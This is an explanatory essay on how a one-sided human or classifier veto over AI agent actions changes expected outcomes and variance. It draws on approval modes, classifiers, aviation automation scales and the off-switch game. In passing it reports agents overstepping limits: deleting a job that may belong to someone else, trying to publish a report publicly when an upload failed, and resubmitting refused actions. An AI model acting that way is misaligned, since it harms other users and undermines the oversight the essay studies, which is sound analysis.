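# How a human veto over AI actions changes expected outcomes and their variance

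## What a one-sided veto is

A one-sided veto is the power to stop a proposed action before it runs, but not to undo it afterwards or choose another in its place. Engineers have discussed this way of sharing a decision between a person and a computer since the 1970s, mostly for aircraft, factories and remotely operated machines. It is now common in AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Many agents pause before an action until someone allows or refuses it. The benefit of the pause, both on average and in the worst cases, depends on how often the AI proposes harmful actions and how well the person recognizes them.

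Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a simple example of a one-sided veto. Suppose a programmer has asked it to change some code, and its next step is to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. In Manual mode, the agent stops and displays the command, a short description of its purpose, and a prompt to approve or reject it. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for commands of that form, approve it and switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions, or reject it. The tests run only if the programmer approves. Rejecting the command without a comment ends the agent's turn. If the programmer adds a comment to the rejection, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

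The AI proposes an action, and a reviewer either lets it run exactly as proposed or refuses it, which leaves the world as it was (the status quo). The refusal is binding because the program around the language model enforces it, rather than the model itself. Instructions in a prompt may shape what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code permits. "Reviewer" can refer to any person or system that holds the veto, but it means a person unless stated otherwise. In practice, the reviewer is often a classifier, which is Anthropic's default for most interactive sessions.

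### Choosing, correcting and undoing

People who talk about keeping a human "in the loop" often mean more than a veto. A reviewer might see several candidate actions and pick the best one. For example, an air traffic controller whose computer lists four ways to keep two aircraft apart can choose among them, which is much more useful than only being able to approve or reject the one the computer ranks first.

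A reviewer might also be able to rewrite the proposal. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent drafts a plan that the programmer can edit in a text editor before any work begins. Programmers can also write hooks, small pieces of code that run automatically on each request and can modify it as well as allow or deny it. At the ordinary yes-or-no prompt, the programmer can't change the command, and a comment attached to a yes reaches the agent only after the command has finished.

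Undoing happens after the action. In another of Claude Code's modes, the agent edits files without asking, and the programmer reviews the changes later. This is tolerable because version history usually makes a text edit easy to reverse, unlike a sent email.

These distinctions are less clear in real products. Refusing an action with a comment comes close to correcting it, since the agent may return with a better proposal. But the agent still chooses the new proposal, and the reviewer can still only accept or refuse it.

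The word "one-sided" describes what follows for outcomes. Let v be the value of the action that the AI proposes, on a scale where the status quo is worth 0. With no review the outcome is v. With a veto it is either v or 0, and the reviewer decides which. A reviewer who never made a mistake would block exactly those actions with a negative v, so that the outcome would be

max(v, 0),

the larger of the two numbers. A reviewer who could choose among n proposals, or none of them, would instead get

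max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, 0),

and this second quantity can grow whenever somebody adds a better option to the list. Suppose an agent proposes a repair worth 1 when a different repair, which it never mentioned, would have been worth 5. No pattern of yeses and noes produces the 5. A veto can remove outcomes worse than the status quo, and it cannot create any that are better than what the AI put forward. In fallible hands it will also remove some good outcomes, because every mistaken refusal turns a positive v into 0.

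Setting the status quo to 0 is a measurement convention and doesn't imply that doing nothing is safe. An action's value is measured against what would have happened without it, so an action that prevents harm has a positive value even if it only keeps things as they are. For example, if a server's disk is filling up, vetoing the command that would clear it lets the problem get worse.

### Consent and exception

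A system needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer is asleep, busy or slow. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of concepts and guidelines for NASA, distinguished two such rules for airline cockpits.

Under management by consent, nothing runs until the person approves it. The automation flies the aircraft towards goals the pilots set, but it needs their agreement before it starts the next phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Billings' example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. The prompt for `npm test` works the same way.

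Under management by exception, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Billings was referring to the flight management systems of the day, which could carry out an entire flight as programmed unless the pilots intervened.

An attentive reviewer with enough time would produce identical results under consent and exception. The two differ when the reviewer doesn't respond. Under consent the action doesn't run, so an absent reviewer holds up good actions along with bad ones. Harmful actions get through under exception, because an action runs unless the reviewer stops it. Consent therefore looks like the safer default, at least where waiting does little harm, but Billings already saw that it could become perfunctory. He wrote that consent had to be informed and that more research was needed on how to keep it that way. A reviewer who approves everything by reflex lets harmful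 actions through, much as an absent reviewer does under exception.

A difficulty specific to management by exception is deciding when to intervene. In 1999 Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reported an experiment on a proposed air traffic control system in which aircraft would largely choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the new rules and had them resolve invented incidents together. The controllers could not easily justify stepping in early, because there was little evidence yet of trouble and intervening would reduce traffic capacity. But if they waited, they would have to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be deteriorating. Dekker and Woods also cited a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were so unsure how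 their actions would interfere with the automatic controls that they frequently let anomalies escalate.

These supervisors had more power than a veto gives, because they could take control themselves, and part of their difficulty was deciding what to do instead. Someone who only has to say "stop" doesn't face that decision. They still have to choose between waiting for more evidence and acting in time, and this trade-off is more severe for a veto because it has no effect once the action has run.

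### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

Both defaults appear on the ten-level scale of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the levels as given in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and adds what each level leaves for the person to do before the action happens.

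| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose from the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Veto, by consent |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto, then acts | Veto, by exception |
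| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The one-sided veto thus occupies levels 5 and 6. Later writers nearly always quote level 6 as "restricted time to veto", but that phrase is a later condensation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the three-page table from 1978, in which the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The older wording describes a veto that a reviewer could actually use, while the newer wording would also fit a countdown too short for anyone to read the proposal. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original diagram of who does what at this level contains no "stop" function, although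 the text clearly requires one.

The numbering also varies between sources because some authors have shortened the list. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* uses five levels for selecting targets, so approval before an attack becomes level 3 and the restricted time to veto becomes level 4. Sharkey, a campaigner on autonomous weapons, finds both unacceptable for selecting targets. He objects to approval because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it, and he expects a short veto window to make the bias worse.

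Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected, a comment repeated in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The original paper was not intended to guide designers. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. That seems right as a criticism of the scale as a general theory of automation, but it matters less here because the 1978 table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and one proposed action awaiting a yes or a no is such a step. The levels work well enough as names for the two defaults, as long as nobody reads the numbers as measurements of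 safety.

### The quantities involved

The value of a veto depends on how often proposed actions are harmful and what the reviewer does with them. The simplest model sorts proposed actions into good ones, which have positive value if they run, and harmful ones, which do damage. Anthropic gives an example of a harmful action from its work on the classifier. A user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else.

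Six symbols describe the situation.

- p, the harm rate, is the share of proposed actions that would do harm.
- g, the gain, is the value of a good action that runs.
- L, the loss, is the damage from a harmful action that runs. L is a positive number, so the outcome is −L.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks. The rest, 1 − d, is the miss rate.
- f, the false-block rate, is the share of good actions that the reviewer blocks.
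- c, the review cost, is the time, money and delay that go into reviewing one action, in the same units as g and L.

The rates d and f are easy to misread because each is a share of a different group. A detection rate of 90% means that the reviewer stops nine in ten harmful actions, not that nine in ten blocked actions were harmful. A reviewer who refuses everything has d = 100% and f = 100%, while one who approves everything has 0% for both.

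Each proposal ends up in one of four cells. Each cell gives the outcome and then the share of all proposals that land there.

| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** | The tests run: outcome g, share (1 − p)(1 − f) | The reviewer refuses harmless tests: outcome 0, share (1 − p)f |
| **Harmful action** | The agent deletes a stranger's job: outcome −L, share p(1 − d) | The reviewer stops the deletion: outcome 0, share pd |

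The four shares add up to 1. Both cells on the right have the value 0 because blocking an action preserves the status quo, whether or not the block was correct. The table omits the review cost c because it is the same in every cell. Somebody has to review each proposal before anyone knows which cell it belongs in.

A veto can change both the expected value of the outcome and its variance, and not necessarily by similar amounts. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around that average. It is the probability-weighted average of their squared distances from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the outcomes. A sure payment of 1 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 2 both have an expected value of 1, but the sure payment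 has a variance of 0 and the coin toss has a variance of 1.

In a running example, the harm rate p is 1%, the gain g from a good action is 1 and the loss L from a harmful one is 100, so one harmful action destroys as much as a hundred good ones produce. A weak reviewer stops d = 15% of harmful actions and holds up f = 3% of good ones. A strong reviewer stops d = 90% of harmful actions and holds up f = 0.5% of good ones.

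These numbers are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and don't describe any particular system. The two detection rates are close to results that the programmer Simon Willison cites from a test with 1,053 paid developers: 13.6% for people and 89% for a classifier. The model also treats all harms as equally large. Real losses range from a wasted afternoon to a destroyed database, and a reviewer may well catch a blatant deletion but miss a subtle one.

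## How a veto changes the expected outcome

The expected value under a veto is the sum of the four cells, each weighted by how often it occurs. Only the actions that run contribute gains and losses, while the cost of review falls on every proposal. Per proposed action, the expected value is

(1 − p)(1 − f)g − p(1 − d)L − c.

The first term is the expected gain from good proposals, which is the share of proposals that are good, times the share of those that the reviewer allows, times the gain from each. The second term is the expected loss from harmful proposals, which is the share of proposals that are harmful, times the share of those that the reviewer fails to veto, times the loss from each. The last term is the cost of review.

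With nobody reviewing, d, f and c are all 0 and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)g − pL. Subtracting this from the full formula leaves the gain from adding a reviewer:

pdL − (1 − p)fg − c.

That is the damage prevented, minus the good work held up, minus the cost of review. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the same terms for gains and losses from a model of a robot that lets an error-prone person decide whether it acts. It uses the average sizes of good and bad outcomes where the formula here has a fixed g and L.

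### The running example

Imagine 1,000 proposals at a harm rate of 1%. The 990 good ones bring in 990 and the ten harmful ones destroy 1,000, so letting everything run loses 10 in total, or 0.01 per action. The weak reviewer stops 1.5 of the harmful actions on average, which saves 150, and wrongly holds up about 30 good ones, which costs about 30. The strong reviewer stops nine harmful actions and holds up about five good ones. With review free (c = 0), the averages are:

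| Policy | Expected value per action | Gain over no review |
|---|---|---|
| No review (allow everything) | −0.01 | 0 |
| Weak reviewer | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Strong reviewer | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0.01 |

The weak reviewer misses 85% of harmful actions but still turns a small average loss into a gain. This takes only a small improvement, because good and harm almost exactly balance in the example.

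The middle column also shows the most effort worth spending on review per action. Blocking everything gives a result of 0 without any review, so review is worthwhile only if the result stays above 0 after subtracting the effort of review. The limit per action is 0.11 for the weak reviewer, 0.885 for the strong one and 0.99 for a perfect one. If a good action saves a programmer ten minutes, the weak reviewer justifies about 66 seconds of review per action, and the strong one almost nine minutes.

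*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule. In the basic version of its cost model, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. The expected harm in the running example is pL = 1, so review would be justified under the rule even at a cost about nine times the weak reviewer's value. The model omits d and f, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer is never wrong. In another version, errors spread through later unreviewed actions, and reviewing only a fraction of actions can then have the lowest cost.

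### The break-even condition

When review is free, a reviewer improves on no review if the damage prevented exceeds the good work held up, so that pdL > (1 − p)fg. Rearranged, the condition is

d/f > (1 − p)g / (pL).

The left side is the rate at which the reviewer blocks harmful actions divided by the rate at which they block good ones, which measures how well they tell the two apart. The right side is the total good in the proposed actions divided by the total harm. In the running example the right side is 0.99, so any reviewer who blocks harmful actions at a higher rate than good ones improves the expected outcome. The weak reviewer's ratio is 5 and the strong reviewer's is 180.

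The right side grows as the AI gets safer. At a harm rate of 0.1% it is about 10, and the weak reviewer, whose skill hasn't changed, now does more damage than good. With a safer AI, having no reviewer is better than having one who isn't better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

Automated classifiers can reach high ratios because they rarely block good actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and 83% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, a ratio of about 200. If L is 100 times g, such a classifier would improve the expected outcome whenever more than about one action in 21,000 is harmful, before counting its running cost. The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases.

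### Two defaults to beat

A reviewer who improves on "allow everything" may still not be worth having, because "block everything" is also available and needs no reviewer either. In practice it means not using the AI for that kind of task. A veto beats it when the good work that gets through outweighs the damage that gets through, or (1 − p)(1 − f)g > p(1 − d)L. Combining the two conditions gives a range:

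(1 − d)/(1 − f) < (1 − p)g / (pL) < d/f.

Below this range, the proposals are so harmful that blocking them all is better, and above it, they are so safe that having a reviewer makes the expected outcome worse. The next table shows the results for different harm rates, with everything else in the running example fixed.

| Harm rate | Allow everything | Block everything | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
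|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 0 | 0.884 | 0.984 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.885 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0 | −0.749 | 0.775 |

At a 2% harm rate, the weak reviewer beats "allow everything" by 0.27 per action but loses to "block everything" by 0.75. A company that introduced such a reviewer would see its average loss fall by about a quarter and could easily conclude that the approval step was working, even though switching the AI off would have been better. At 0.1%, the weak reviewer is better than blocking everything but slightly worse than having no reviewer. The weak reviewer beats both defaults only at harm rates between 0.20% and 1.13%, while the strong reviewer does so from about one harmful action in 18,000 up to 9%.

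Medical researchers use the same pair of comparisons for diagnostic tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains a method that compares a test with treating every patient and with treating none. If disease corresponds to harm and treatment to blocking, the method's "net benefit" is the gain over no review divided by L. The method also allows for subtracting the harm of the test itself, which corresponds to c.

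Their hypothetical example concerns men with a raised result on a blood test, 10% of whom have a high-grade prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. If a doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, using the second test to decide whom to biopsy is better than biopsying everyone or no one. If the doctor considers it 49 times as bad, biopsying everyone is best, but using the test is still better than biopsying no one. The best choice changes because the doctor weighs the two mistakes differently, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

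A simulation of approval gates for coding agents produced a similar result. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an automated guard decided which of 125 actions to let through and which to send to a person. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. Sending almost everything to the person minimized the total penalty. The average penalty per action was about 14.5 when everything was let through and about 0.6 when everything went to the person, so the guard could improve little on sending everything. However, Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases and labelled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, and the calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake. The guard would have helped more with a safer mix of actions or a lower penalty for misses.

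### Outcomes that vary by degree

A fixed L leaves out the possibility that a reviewer's mistakes depend on how much damage is at stake. Suppose nine in ten harmful actions cause a loss of 10 each and the tenth causes a loss of 910, so the average is still 100. A reviewer who catches all the small ones and misses every large one still has a detection rate of 90%, but prevents only 9% of the damage. With the strong reviewer's false-block rate, the expected value falls from 0.885 to 0.075. That is lower than the weak reviewer's 0.11, if the weak reviewer's misses don't depend on the size of the loss. Ranking reviewers by the share of harmful actions they catch can therefore put the worse one first.

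A more general model drops the two categories and lets an action's value be an uncertain quantity U, which can be anything from very bad to very good. A perfect veto turns U into max(U, 0). If U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected value under a perfect veto is

m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. The share of actions that run is Φ(m/s), so the first term is what those actions would bring if their average value were the same as for all actions. Their average is higher because the reviewer has removed the bad ones, and the second term adds the difference.

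With m = 0 and s = 1, half of all actions are harmful and the average action is worth 0. The formula gives φ(0), or about 0.40. Without a reviewer, the best policy is to allow everything or block everything, and both yield 0 on average. The reviewer adds only knowledge of U, so 0.40 is the value of that information, meaning the most utility anyone should give up to learn U before deciding.

In general, the value of a perfect reviewer's information is the formula's result minus the larger of m and 0, which is the expected outcome of the better blanket policy. With s still at 1, this value drops from 0.40 when m is 0 to 0.08 when m is 1, and to less than 0.01 when m is 2. It is also 0.08 when m is −1, because allowing the few good actions in a mostly bad stream adds as much value as blocking the few bad actions in a mostly good one. A veto is worth most when the two blanket policies have similar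 expected outcomes and the outcomes of individual actions vary widely.

Real reviewers have incomplete information about U. Suppose a reviewer's estimate of U has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, and the reviewer makes the best use of it by blocking whenever the estimate is negative. At m = 0, the veto raises the expected outcome by 0.20, half as much as it would with perfect knowledge. At m = 1, it adds only 0.004, about a twentieth of the gain with perfect knowledge. When most actions are good, a reviewer needs strong evidence to justify blocking one, and this reviewer seldom has it.

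In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) likened the benefit of a rational person's veto to the theorem that free information can't lower the expected value for someone who uses it well. Yet the weak reviewer makes things worse at a harm rate of 0.1%, because a veto makes the reviewer's opinion binding even when it would be best to ignore it. With L a hundred times g, an action is worth running if its chance of doing harm is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an action that the weak reviewer refuses has only a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so it should run anyway. At 2%, an action that the weak reviewer approves still has a 1.8% chance of being harmful and shouldn't run. In both cases the verdict is too unreliable to change a sensible decision, and acting on it only adds errors. A reviewer who knew the harm rate could adjust by blocking more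 or less readily, which would change d and f together.

### What a blocked action really costs

These calculations give every blocked action a value of 0, which leaves out any harm caused by stopping to ask. On 20 December 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Waymo acknowledged that the delays contributed to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the cars froze and caused traffic jams.

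Blocking an action partway through a task can be worse than never starting the task. A car stopped at a junction, for example, is worse for everybody than one that never set out. If each blocked action in the running example caused a loss of 0.5, measured against never having started the task, the weak reviewer's expected value would fall from 0.11 to 0.095. The expected value of blocking everything would fall from 0 to −0.5, and allowing everything, at −0.01, would become the better default. The San Francisco case also shows a problem with treating c as a constant. Waymo set up its confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and the loss from each check rose sharply once many cars requested one at the same time. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

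The other assumption, that a blocked action's gain is lost, fails when the agent can try again. When Anthropic's classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way, so a wrongly blocked action usually requires one retry. If retrying recovers 90% of the gain, a false block loses only a tenth of g, and the weak reviewer becomes worth having even at a harm rate of 0.1%. A correct refusal may also lead to a safer action that achieves the same goal, which would make the veto worth more than the formula gives.

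Retries also give harmful actions more chances to get through. Suppose an agent resubmits every refused action unchanged up to two more times, and the reviewer judges each attempt independently. The strong reviewer's chance of stopping a harmful action falls from 90% to 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the expected value falls from 0.885 to about 0.72. A reviewer who recognizes the repeated request would do better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code returns to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, which limits the number of attempts.

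The action an agent substitutes for a vetoed one may also be worse than the original. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt to publish. A veto did not cause the upload to fail, but a veto can lead an agent to look for alternatives in the same way.

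### Whether to let the AI propose at all

"Block everything" means leaving the task undone, but a person could often do it without the AI. If a programmer working alone would achieve 0.5 per action after counting their time, the AI is worth using with the strong reviewer but not with the weak one. With the weak reviewer it achieves only 0.11, although that still beats both defaults.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should hand decisions to an agent whose values may differ from their own. They treat this as a question to settle before working out how to cooperate with the AI. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach (the options and situations open to it).

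To hand every possible decision to an agent that shares their values, a person must "totally trust" it, meaning that whenever they learn that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, they expect it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ, a person who learned its beliefs and values would have to adopt its preferences between any two acts, which few people would do for any adviser, human or artificial.

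Handing over a limited kind of decision requires much less. Suppose someone has no idea whether it will rain and must accept or refuse a bet on it. Their adviser always forecasts either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, but is very underconfident, since it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast. The person should let the adviser decide, whatever odds the bet offers. The two would still disagree about some bets, because a 60% forecast would make the person certain of rain, and they would then want to accept some bets that the adviser refuses.

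One of the paper's examples can be read as a veto. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut for 0. On her own, she would always open it, for an average of 2. She could instead let Bob decide. He learns one amount that the box doesn't contain, but he values each amount in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Because Alice would always open the box, Bob can only change the outcome by keeping it shut, as a reviewer would. He does this in half of the cases where it holds a loss and a quarter of those where it holds a prize. His d/f is therefore 2, below this box's break-even ratio of 2.2. Letting Bob decide brings an average of 1.92, slightly less than the 2 Alice gets by ignoring him.

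If Bob shared Alice's values, the average would be 2.33 and she should let him decide. He would wrongly refuse only boxes that hold 3, whereas the misaligned Bob sometimes refuses an 8. His detection and false-block rates are the same in both cases, so misalignment can lower the average without changing either rate.

Access to more options can outweigh such losses. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach three boxes, while Bob can reach those three and two better ones. If each box a person can reach is equally likely to come up, the average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Alice could pay Bob 1 per decision to choose for her and still do better on average than if she chose herself. An AI offers the same kind of advantage when it can propose repairs that a programmer would never have thought of.

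Herrmann and colleagues point out that reach can also make outcomes much worse if it includes much worse options. Their agent decides alone, so no one can stop it from taking such an option. A veto would let the person keep the better proposals and refuse the worse ones, to the extent that they can tell them apart. The theory also assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and goals and always choose what they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this is rarely true of AI systems built on neural networks, and they expect the problem to be harder with real systems, whose goals are more difficult to read.

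## How a veto changes the spread of outcomes, for one action and for many

The expected value doesn't show how far a single outcome is likely to be from the average. Let a be the share of proposals that are good and run, and b the share that are harmful and run:

a = (1 − p)(1 − f)

b = p(1 − d)

The mean outcome before the review cost is then M = ag − bL. The review cost lowers every outcome by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread.

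Variance is the average of the squared outcomes minus the square of their average. The squared outcome is g² for a share a of proposals, L² for a share b, and 0 for the rest, which gives

variance = ag² + bL² − M².

With no reviewer, the variance in the running example is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 100² − 0.01², or about 101, so the standard deviation is 10.05.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
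|---|---|---|---|
| No review | −0.01 | 100.99 | 10.05 |
| Weak reviewer | 0.11 | 85.95 | 9.27 |
| Strong reviewer | 0.885 | 10.20 | 3.19 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The weak reviewer turns an average loss into an average gain, but it cuts the standard deviation of each action's outcome by only 8% compared with no review.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the term bL², because squaring makes a loss of 100 count ten thousand times as much as a gain of 1. The variance is therefore roughly proportional to the miss rate, and the standard deviation to the square root of the miss rate. A reviewer has to stop about three-quarters of harmful actions to halve the standard deviation, and about 99 in 100 to cut it to a tenth.

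When harms differ in size, the detection rate is an even poorer guide to the spread than to the mean. In the earlier case of many harms of 10 and a few of 910, the standard deviation without review is 28.8. The reviewer who catches only the small harms detects 90% of all harms but leaves the standard deviation almost unchanged. A reviewer who catches only the large ones detects just 10% but reduces it to about 1. If this reviewer has the strong reviewer's false-block rate, the mean is 0.895, slightly better than with the strong reviewer. Wängberg and colleagues compared only expected values, so they needed only average gains and losses. The variance also depends on the average squared loss, and a few very large harms can account for most of that.

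### Mistakes that increase the variance

A perfect veto never raises the variance. Variance is half the average squared difference between two independently drawn outcomes. If two proposals are both good, both run and the difference stays the same. If both are harmful, the reviewer blocks both and the difference falls to zero. If only one is harmful, blocking it shrinks the difference, for example from 8 to 3 when the proposals are worth 3 and −5. No pair ends up further apart, so the average squared difference can't grow.

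This argument fails for a reviewer who makes mistakes, because such a reviewer can treat two identical actions differently. If two good actions are worth 1 each, and the reviewer lets one run but wrongly blocks the other, the outcomes are 1 and 0, and the veto has created a gap where there was none.

When harms are small, this effect can dominate. Suppose the harm rate is 1%, g and L are both 1, and the reviewer blocks half of the harmful actions and a fifth of the good ones. The reviewer then lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.787 and raises the variance from 0.040 to 0.178. The false blocks alone would raise the variance to 0.190, and catching half of the harmful actions lowers it only slightly. The variance rises because 99% of actions have the same outcome without the reviewer, whereas with the reviewer about a fifth produce nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

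A false block moves an outcome from g to 0. A small increase in the false-block rate therefore raises the variance when 0 is further than g from the mean M, which happens when M is above g/2, and lowers it when M is below g/2. For a large increase, the same test applies to the midpoint between the old and new means. Catching more harmful actions lowers the variance whenever M is above −L/2, which holds for any AI that somebody would sensibly consider using.

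The strong reviewer's mean of 0.885 is above g/2, so extra false blocks would widen the spread, though much less than the harmful actions that get through do. The weak reviewer's mean of 0.11 is below g/2, so extra false blocks would narrow the spread. If the weak reviewer blocked half of all good actions instead of 3%, the standard deviation would fall from 9.27 to 9.24, and the mean would fall from 0.11 to −0.36. Blocking everything would reduce the standard deviation to 0. A smaller spread is worth having only if the mean doesn't fall too much.

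### The incentive to propose bolder actions

The calculations so far take the AI's proposals as given. But a veto also changes which proposals do best on average. Consider an action that turns out at +s or −s with equal probability, so that p is 50% and g and L are both s. With no review, the average is 0 whatever the size of s. Under a veto, it is

M = s(d − f)/2.

If the reviewer blocks harmful actions at a higher rate than good ones, this average rises with s. Anyone who is judged on the average result therefore does better by proposing more extreme actions. The variance, meanwhile, rises with the square of s:

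variance = s²[(2 − d − f)/2 − (d − f)²/4].

With the weak reviewer, the mean is 0.06s and the standard deviation is 0.95s. Raising s from 1 to 10 raises the mean from 0.06 to 0.6, but it also raises the standard deviation from 0.95 to 9.5. With the strong reviewer, the mean is higher, at 0.45s, and the standard deviation is lower, at 0.59s.

The running example shows the same reversal. Without a reviewer, doubling both g and L doubles the average loss per action from 0.01 to 0.02. With the strong reviewer, doubling them raises the average gain from 0.885 to 1.77 and the standard deviation from 3.19 to 6.39. A veto can therefore make bolder actions worthwhile, at least for people who care only about the average.

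In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern from the robot's side. Their robot doesn't know the value U of its action to the person, and it can act at once, switch itself off or ask first. If U follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

s²R − |m|C.

R is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises as U rises, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If a person's refusals are unrelated to U, R is 0, and deferring to them is no better than switching the robot off at random. This corresponds to d = f in the simpler model, where a larger s adds nothing to the mean. The gain usually grows more slowly than s², because R usually shrinks as s grows. For a perfect reviewer and an m of 0, the earlier figure of 0.40 becomes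 0.40s, so the gain is proportional to s.

The strength of the incentive depends on whether bold actions are easier or harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a reviewer who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. If an action is worth +β or −β, this reviewer catches 73% of the harmful ones and blocks 27% of the good ones. If it is worth +3β or −3β, they catch 95% and block 5%, so tripling the stakes raises the mean almost sixfold. But bold actions may also be unfamiliar, and the reviewer's judgement could then get worse as the stakes rise. Tripling s raises the mean only if d − f stays above a third of what it was.

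Owners of companies with large debts also have this incentive. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, describe an owner-manager who can choose between two investments with the same expected payoff, one riskier than the other. In their model, an owner with no debt is indifferent between them. But suppose the owner sells bonds on a promise to make the safer investment, then makes the riskier one. The bondholders never receive more than the fixed sum they were promised, so the owner keeps the extra gain from an exceptionally good result, while the bondholders bear most of the loss from a disastrous one. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own liability is limited to a small stake.

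If the investment brings in X and the debt is D, the owner receives max(X − D, 0), which has the same shape as the outcome max(U, 0) under a perfect veto. In both cases a floor cuts off the bad outcomes and leaves the good ones, so a wider spread raises the average. But the company's losses still happen and somebody else pays for them, whereas a perfect veto prevents the losses. A real reviewer is somewhere in between, because some of the bold actions that go wrong will get past them, and the damage falls on whoever owns the files or the server.

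### Good surprises and bad ones

Good and bad surprises of the same size add equally to variance. In the example where false blocks more than quadrupled the variance, the reviewer also halved the number of harmful actions, so someone who worried only about harm would have considered the review an improvement.

Investors have the same problem with volatility, their name for the standard deviation of returns. *Volatility* (Estrada, 2026) gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose shares had an annual volatility of 91.7% between 1995 and 2004. Most of that came from 1999, when they gained 289.8%. Harry Markowitz, the economist who made variance the standard measure of investment risk in the 1950s, considered an alternative from early on, the semideviation, which counts only outcomes below a chosen benchmark. It is the square root of the average squared shortfall, with all other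 outcomes counted as 0.

With the status quo as the benchmark, the semideviation under a veto is L√b. In the example where g and L are both 1, the veto lowers the semideviation from 0.10 to 0.07 but raises the ordinary standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.42. A veto cannot raise this semideviation, however many mistakes the reviewer makes, because blocking an action replaces its outcome with 0, which is not a shortfall.

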